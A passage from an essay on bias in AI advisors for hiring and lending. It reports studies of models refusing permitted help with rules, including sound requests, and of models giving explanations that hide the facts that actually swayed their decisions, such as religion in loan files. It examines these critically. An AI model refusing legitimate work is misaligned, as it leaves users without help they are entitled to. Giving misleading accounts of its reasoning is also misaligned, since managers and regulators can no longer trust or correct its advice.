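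They also describe a mistake in their earlier draft. They had found that the gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups was about 2.4 times the gap between two identical runs. Even if the model treats everyone alike, six random scores spread out about 2.25 times as far as two on average, so most of the apparent bias came from comparing six numbers with two. An employer that tests several groups at once can avoid this by running the same file under the same name six times and measuring the spread of those scores.

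### The way people write

People also reveal their background in how they write. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite US consumers' complaints about financial companies, each in 36 styles. The styles were meant to suggest different ages, places, levels of education and social classes while keeping every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

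Complaints written in a style that suggested an older, college-educated or wealthier writer did slightly better, but in the main test, on 1,000 complaints, no gap in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of the time. In the one system where Priest could separate the causes, consistent effects of the writer's apparent background accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the variation between versions. Most of the rest came from the particular rewording, the order of the options and random noise.

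Changing a relevant fact in a complaint, such as adding a documented bank error, had at least 49 times as much effect on the systems' decisions as changing the style. Two models that checked a sample of the rewrites flagged a few for altering the facts, but decisions still varied among the versions that neither model flagged.

Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps for education and class by about 90%, but it didn't make individual decisions more stable, and it reversed two of the gaps in another system. A lender could use the same step to reduce a measured bias against less educated writers, but it would have to check the result. An applicant's outcome might still depend on how the rewriting model phrased the letter.

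Résumés raise the same problem. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested six setups of open models on candidates created with known levels of competence, varying the wording, layout and polish of each candidate's résumé. It found that picking out stronger candidates and deciding consistently across versions of a résumé were separate abilities. An employer that checks only whether its advisor can recognise a good bookkeeper may miss that the advisor also rewards a polished résumé. No law protects people with plain résumés, but polish can be a proxy for education or for having grown up speaking English.

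### Why the results point in different directions

Some of the apparent conflicts between studies come from the size of the tests. Veldanda and colleagues found no racial or gender bias in GPT-3.5, while Gao and colleagues found gaps of about 2 points. The earlier Veldanda study used only 334 résumés and a threshold designed to catch gaps of about 15 per cent, so it would almost certainly have missed gaps that small.

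The studies also report their results in different units. If a model advances 10 per cent of male candidates and selects women 13 per cent more often, it advances 11.3 per cent of the women, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. That is well within the range that Gao and colleagues found. In the same units, Wang and colleagues' result looks much less dramatic. Wang and colleagues also stated each candidate's race and sex directly, whereas many other studies relied on names to signal them. Vohra and Ravikiran, who used names, found no gap that remained after correction.

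Models differ, sometimes widely. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), open models recommended men or women for 332,044 real job advertisements from India. The share of recommendations that went to women ranged from 1.4 per cent for Ministral to 87.3 per cent for Gemma. An employer can't predict how its own model will behave from an average across models. In lending, GPT-4 Turbo disadvantaged Black mortgage applicants in Bowen and colleagues' experiment, while Tripathy and Buckmann found almost no gap in Gemma 3 12B's approvals.

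The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model is asked to recommend. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), all four models tested advised people with male names to ask for higher salaries. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models recommended lower starting salaries to users whose writing suggested they were not white, even when their qualifications were the same. So an advisor might prefer a woman for a job and then suggest a lower salary for her than for a man.

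One possible reason is that models treat pay as a question about what people usually earn and hiring as a question about who deserves the job. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference can change a model's choice. Six models were given 697 cases, each with two equally qualified people, and asked either who was likely to get the better outcome or who should get it. In one case about a technician's job, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the more privileged candidate would win but chose the other when asked who should. GPT-5.5 treated the two equally both times. A manager who asks an advisor "Who would do well here?" may therefore get a prediction of how other people's prejudices will affect the candidates, when the manager wanted a judgement of merit.

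When forced to choose between identical candidates, all six models favoured whoever came first. Bhargava and colleagues had always listed the privileged candidate first, which made some models seem to favour privilege. When the researchers averaged the results over both orders, the models leaned towards the disadvantaged candidate. A study that never reverses the order can therefore get the direction of a bias wrong.

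### Whether favouring a disadvantaged group is the same fault

Gao and colleagues hold that bias in either direction is unacceptable, because a screener that systematically favours one group doesn't treat people equally. A man who loses a job because the advisor prefers women loses it for a reason unrelated to the work, as would a woman if the advisor preferred men. US law protects both on the same terms, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames*.

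Some people see an important difference between favouring disadvantaged people and favouring advantaged ones. Bhargava and colleagues use equal treatment as their standard but acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action might require an employer to favour the disadvantaged candidate when two are equally qualified. Followers of John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off, might require the same. On Hellman's account, a slight preference for Black applicants doesn't demean white applicants, because it doesn't repeat a history of treating them as inferior. Lippert-Rasmussen would count the harm as greater when it falls on people who are already badly off.

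A practical version of this argument is that the advisor's preference makes up for human bias. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, employers gave equally qualified Black applicants 32 per cent fewer positive responses. The researchers also found that models selected Black candidates 9 per cent more often on average. If such an employer then chose from a model's selections, Black candidates would still end up about 26 per cent behind, so the preference would reduce the injustice without creating a new one. But the advisor has no information on whether the employer is biased. If the manager is fair, the advisor's preference is the only bias in the process.

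The measured preferences also fit neither defence well. Favouring a disadvantaged candidate over an equally qualified one only breaks a tie, but an advantage worth a year of education can put a woman ahead of a more qualified man. The same models also penalise disabled candidates on average, whom employers have treated even worse than Black candidates in field experiments. Nobody trying to compensate for past discrimination would choose that combination, so it looks more like a side effect of training than a policy.

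Penalising a disadvantaged group may well be a graver moral wrong than favouring it. An employer can accept this and still treat both as faults in an advisor, because in each case the advisor is weighing a fact the employer told it to leave out. An employer that wants to favour a group, where the law allows this, should decide how much, say so publicly and apply the preference itself.

The employer assessing the job candidate should therefore look for unearned credit as well as unfair penalties, because any credit for raising children disadvantages a childless applicant with the same bookkeeping skills.

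## Wording the advice and accounting for what was left out

Suppose an employer has told its advisor to ignore a job candidate's children, and its tests suggest that the advisor does so. A manager may still type, "She has two toddlers, so bear that in mind." The advisor could assess the candidate without commenting on the remark, explain that the children don't count, or decline to assess her at all.

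### Silence, a stated exclusion or a refusal

The advice should include a sentence telling this manager that the children don't count, why they don't, and who could change that. Leaving it out would make the advice shorter but would mislead him, because he asked the advisor to weigh the children and will probably assume that it did. He also needs the reason because it determines what he can do next.

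| Why the fact doesn't count | Example | What the advisor can write | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law forbids it | a mother's small children, where a father's wouldn't count | "The law doesn't allow the firm to hold this against her." | nobody at the firm, though its lawyers can correct a misreading |
| The employer's policy excludes it | any parent's small children | "Company policy excludes family circumstances from hiring decisions." | whoever is responsible for the policy |
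| It has no bearing on the criteria | how frightened a loan applicant felt | "The lending criteria don't cover this." | whoever sets the criteria |
| Nobody has confirmed it | the date a carer started work | "This would count if you can confirm it." | the manager, by getting evidence |

An advisor that writes only "I can't consider that" hides these differences. The manager may then mistake a company policy for a law, or think he can waive a law.

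Mentioning an excluded fact when nobody has asked about it can do harm. If the advisor writes "I have disregarded her pregnancy", a manager who skipped that page of her file learns that she is pregnant. Even a vague note about excluded personal details reveals something if it appears only on some files. The employer can avoid this by putting the same sentence on every recommendation, such as "Company policy excludes family and health details from this assessment", and keeping the specifics in a separate record.

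Declining the whole request makes sense only when the advisor can't give useful help without the excluded fact, as when a manager asks which of four candidates is most likely to become pregnant. In other cases, a refusal leaves the manager to decide alone, with the candidate's letter in front of him and no help comparing her bookkeeping with the other candidates'.

An advisor can give two recommendations, one that counts a fact and one that doesn't, when the fact is hardship that a lender may lawfully consider. It can write that the minimum score points to refusal, but that the rest of the file would support the loan if the credit manager waived the minimum. It should not do this with a fact that the law excludes, because writing "If her children counted, I would reject her" gives the manager the advice it was supposed to withhold.

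### Refusing to weigh and refusing to help

Language models sometimes refuse requests they could properly have helped with. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied this by asking 18 configurations of models from seven families for help in getting round rules. Most of the 1,290 requests concerned what they call defeated rules, where the rule was unjust or absurd, its author had no authority to make it, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. For example, a request might concern a housing policy that discriminates against families. The rest concerned sound rules and served as a control.

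The models gave usable help with 24.6 per cent of the requests about defeated rules and 4.2 per cent of those about sound ones, so they distinguished between the two to some extent. But they declined the other 75.4 per cent of requests about defeated rules, and still declined 59.6 per cent when an answer required no dangerous knowledge.

In 57.5 per cent of the defeated-rule cases, the reply discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. The true share is probably lower, because human checkers found that the model classifying the replies overcounted these discussions. Still, more than half of the refusals included one, so recognising a problem with a rule often didn't lead a model to help.

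Greater willingness to help didn't mean better judgement. Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent of the requests about defeated rules, the highest figure in the study, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade sound rules.

The 75 per cent figure overstates how often users got nothing, because Pattison and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it offers sympathy, alternatives or a legal route but not the evasion the user wanted. For an AI advisor, such a reply is often right. A manager who wants to keep a carer on despite a dismissal rule with no exceptions needs to know who can grant an exception, not how to hide his late arrivals.

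The users in the study wanted to break a rule themselves, whereas a manager wants advice about someone else, so the results don't show how often an advisor would refuse to assess a file because it mentions a pregnancy. An employer can find out by recording refusals as a separate outcome in its counterfactual tests. Suppose the advisor refused to assess 6 per cent of files that mention a pregnancy and 1 per cent of the matched files. Pregnant candidates would lose the benefit of the advice more often, even if the advice was identical whenever the advisor gave any.

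### What the developers' rules cover

The makers of the leading models publish rules for how the models should behave. These rules support saying which considerations are being left out and then helping with the rest, but give an employer little guidance on which facts about a candidate to exclude.

OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms.

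Fairness isn't one of the five headings. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule called "Uphold fairness" from the February 2025 version. It barred models from favouring or disfavouring people because of protected traits in decisions affecting their lives or livelihoods, unless the law and the context warranted it. An employer that wants this rule should write it into its own instructions, where a later revision by OpenAI can't change it.

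In an earlier version from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) also described how to refuse part of a request. The model should briefly explain why it can't give a full answer and help as far as it can. If a request seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, the model should mention the conflict and respect the user's decision.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's rules for its Claude models. It distinguishes operators, the businesses that set Claude up, from users, who type the requests. Claude should generally follow an operator's unexplained instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, as a new employee would. A lender can therefore tell Claude to disregard hardship letters without giving a reason. But Claude should refuse an instruction to mark down mothers, as an employee should refuse to do something illegal.

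The constitution also forbids Claude from helping an operator discriminate illegally against users. A job candidate is usually neither an operator nor a user, and she may not know that Claude has read her file. Claude should still consider the interests of third parties like her, though it does not represent them. Askell and colleagues compare this to being honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation.

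They also point out that users may not be able to see the operator's instructions. This affects how the advisor should word an exclusion. A manager who has never seen the firm's instructions will be puzzled by "You told me to ignore her children", but will understand "The firm's instructions exclude family circumstances."

Askell and colleagues write of refusals that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", and they accept that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a way to check compliance with such rules by turning each published statement into test prompts and using models, including the developer's own, to judge the answers. An employer could do the same with its own policy if people check some of the judgements.

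### Why the stated reasons don't prove exclusion

When an advisor writes "I gave no weight to her children", it makes a claim about how it reached its advice, and that claim can be wrong. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) shows this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, both models received worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always A. They then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. Misleading features of this kind lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 sets of tasks.

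*Biases in the Blind Spot* looks for the same problem in hiring, lending and university admissions. The method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which facts matter:

1. A language model reads 30 files and suggests facts that might influence a decision.
2. It writes matched versions of many files for each fact, and another check discards facts whose versions differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides each case and explains its decision.
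4. The researchers look at the pairs in which the decision changed. They report a hidden influence if the changes run significantly more in one direction and the explanations cite the fact in no more than 30 per cent of those pairs.

They tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,336 hiring files and 2,500 loan files. The table shows the main hidden influences.

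| Decision | What the models favoured | Models affected | Size in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Interview | names or affiliations suggesting a Black candidate | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loan | women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loan | minority ethnicity or religion | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loan | proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loan | a formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |

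Two loan files differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, saying the applicant's debts were too high for their income. It approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Religion appeared in neither explanation, and a loan officer who read only one of them would have found nothing wrong with it.

Individual figures need some caution, because about a third of the reported effects have 95 per cent intervals that include zero. The method can also miss influences. When the researchers secretly instructed a copy of Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain facts, the method missed 6 of the 40 preferences. Training a model to reason at length didn't seem to make its explanations more complete. On loans, QwQ-32B had as many hidden influences as a related model without that training.

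The method treats a fact as mentioned even if the explanation dismisses it, as when Grok 4.1 Fast described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If an advisor writes this in most of the cases where such a detail changes its decision, the method won't report the detail as a hidden influence. An employer whose advisor routinely says which facts it excluded should therefore omit the filter for mentioned facts and look at every fact that changes the advice.

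An advisor should therefore describe the rule without claiming to have followed it. The manager can check "Company policy excludes family circumstances" against the policy, but only a counterfactual test can support "Her family circumstances had no effect on this recommendation."

### What to record, and what to tell the person

Someone may later ask why the advice left out the most striking fact in a file. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why an AI system treats them as it does, so that they can raise concerns about fairness. The employer needs a record to answer those concerns. An entry for an employee who was late while caring for his mother might look like this.

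| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact | his mother cried whenever he left for work |
| Where it appears | his letter, second paragraph |
| What the firm did | left it in the file and instructed the advisor to disregard it |
| Ground | the policy depends on whether he was caring for a relative |
| Who set the exclusion | head of personnel, current attendance policy |
| Who can reverse it | head of personnel, with written reasons |
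| Evidence that it works | date and result of the latest counterfactual test |

The advisor can draft the first two entries, but the firm should complete the others from its own policy and test results. Otherwise the record is just another explanation by the model. If someone reverses an exclusion, the record should include their name and reason, so the firm can check whether it makes exceptions more readily for some groups of employees than for others.

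Such records can contain the information that the firm wanted to keep from its managers, so the firm should limit access to them. US family-leave rules already require employers to keep medical records about an employee's relatives in confidential files, separate from personnel files.

Loan applicants in the United States have a right to know why they were refused. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses a consumer loan, it must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It can't simply say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

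An advisor's summary such as "score below the minimum" is therefore not enough for the notice. The lender has to identify what lowered the score, for example missed payments on an earlier mortgage. It doesn't have to list the facts it ignored, so it can leave out the applicant's letter about losing her home.

The official commentary on the regulation requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If the advisor marked an applicant down for informal writing and the lender relied on its advice, a notice that mentions only her debts may be false, even if the loan officer believes it. The lender needs criteria it can check and tests showing that other facts don't change the result, because copying the model's explanation into the notice doesn't solve this problem.

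### Two replies about the lateness case

The manager of the employee who was late while caring for his mother gives the advisor the attendance log, the policy and his letter. She says the letter made her cry, and asks the advisor to consider how upset the employee's mother was each morning.

If the policy recognises caring duties, the advisor could reply:

> I recommend a final warning instead of dismissal, as long as you can confirm when his mother's carer started. He has been late 14 times, and the firm normally dismisses people after 12, but the attendance policy provides for a final warning when someone was late because they were caring for a sick relative. Twelve of the 14 late arrivals came between his mother's stroke in March and the carer's start in June. The care agency's first invoice would confirm the date, as would a short statement from a relative if he has no invoice. You asked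 me to consider how upset his mother was, but the policy depends on whether he was caring for her, so her distress shouldn't change the penalty. Before you issue the warning, I suggest asking the personnel department whether any of those mornings were protected family leave. If they were, the firm can't count them against him, and he may not have reached the limit.

If the policy is silent, the reply has to change:

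> I recommend not dismissing him until the head of personnel has decided whether to make an exception. The normal penalty for 14 late arrivals is dismissal. The policy doesn't mention caring for relatives, so it neither provides for an exception nor rules one out. Twelve of the late arrivals came between his mother's stroke in March and the carer's start in June. He has been late once since then, which suggests that the problem is largely over. If the head of personnel allows an exception, I recommend a final warning, once you have confirmed the carer's start date. Otherwise, the normal penalty applies, unless some of those mornings were protected family leave. I recommend checking that in either case. You asked me to consider how upset his mother was, but her distress doesn't show why he was late or whether he will be late again, so it shouldn't affect the penalty. You could ask him separately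 whether he needs support.

The request for a delay in the second reply is reasonable, even if it seems to favour the employee, because waiting a few days does the firm little harm and a dismissal is hard to undo.

### Whether the advisor overrides the manager

A manager may object that she is responsible for the decision and that software should not rule out her reasons. She may know things that aren't in the file. Also, if thousands of firms use the same model, its developer's view of what is relevant could quietly replace theirs.

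Under OpenAI's current rules, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Mowshowitz takes this to mean that a model should warn people when it thinks they are making a mistake and then let them make it.

The objection holds for exclusions that the model makes on its own and doesn't disclose. If the advisor decides that hardship letters are irrelevant and omits them from its summary without saying so, the loan officer will believe she has seen everything that matters. Neither she nor the lender can correct a choice they don't know about.

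This objection is much weaker against an exclusion that the employer has written down. If a manager wants to take a candidate's children into account, she is the one departing from the firm's decision. She may have good reasons, but she should put them to whoever is responsible for the policy. She also cannot authorise what the law forbids, since the candidate would bear the consequences.

If the advisor says what it left out, the manager can disagree with the exclusion. But a busy manager may approve whatever the advisor recommends, in which case the decision won't account for anything the advice left out. So the explanation should appear next to the recommendation, where she will see it before she approves.

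The hardest case is when an advisor has no instructions about a lawful consideration, such as hardship described in a loan applicant's letter. It can't avoid taking a position, because either counting the hardship or ignoring it means deciding whether it's relevant. It should ask the loan officer whether the lender wants hardship counted. If it has to answer immediately, it can apply the written criteria, state that it has assumed hardship doesn't count, and report any facts in the letter that would matter if it does.
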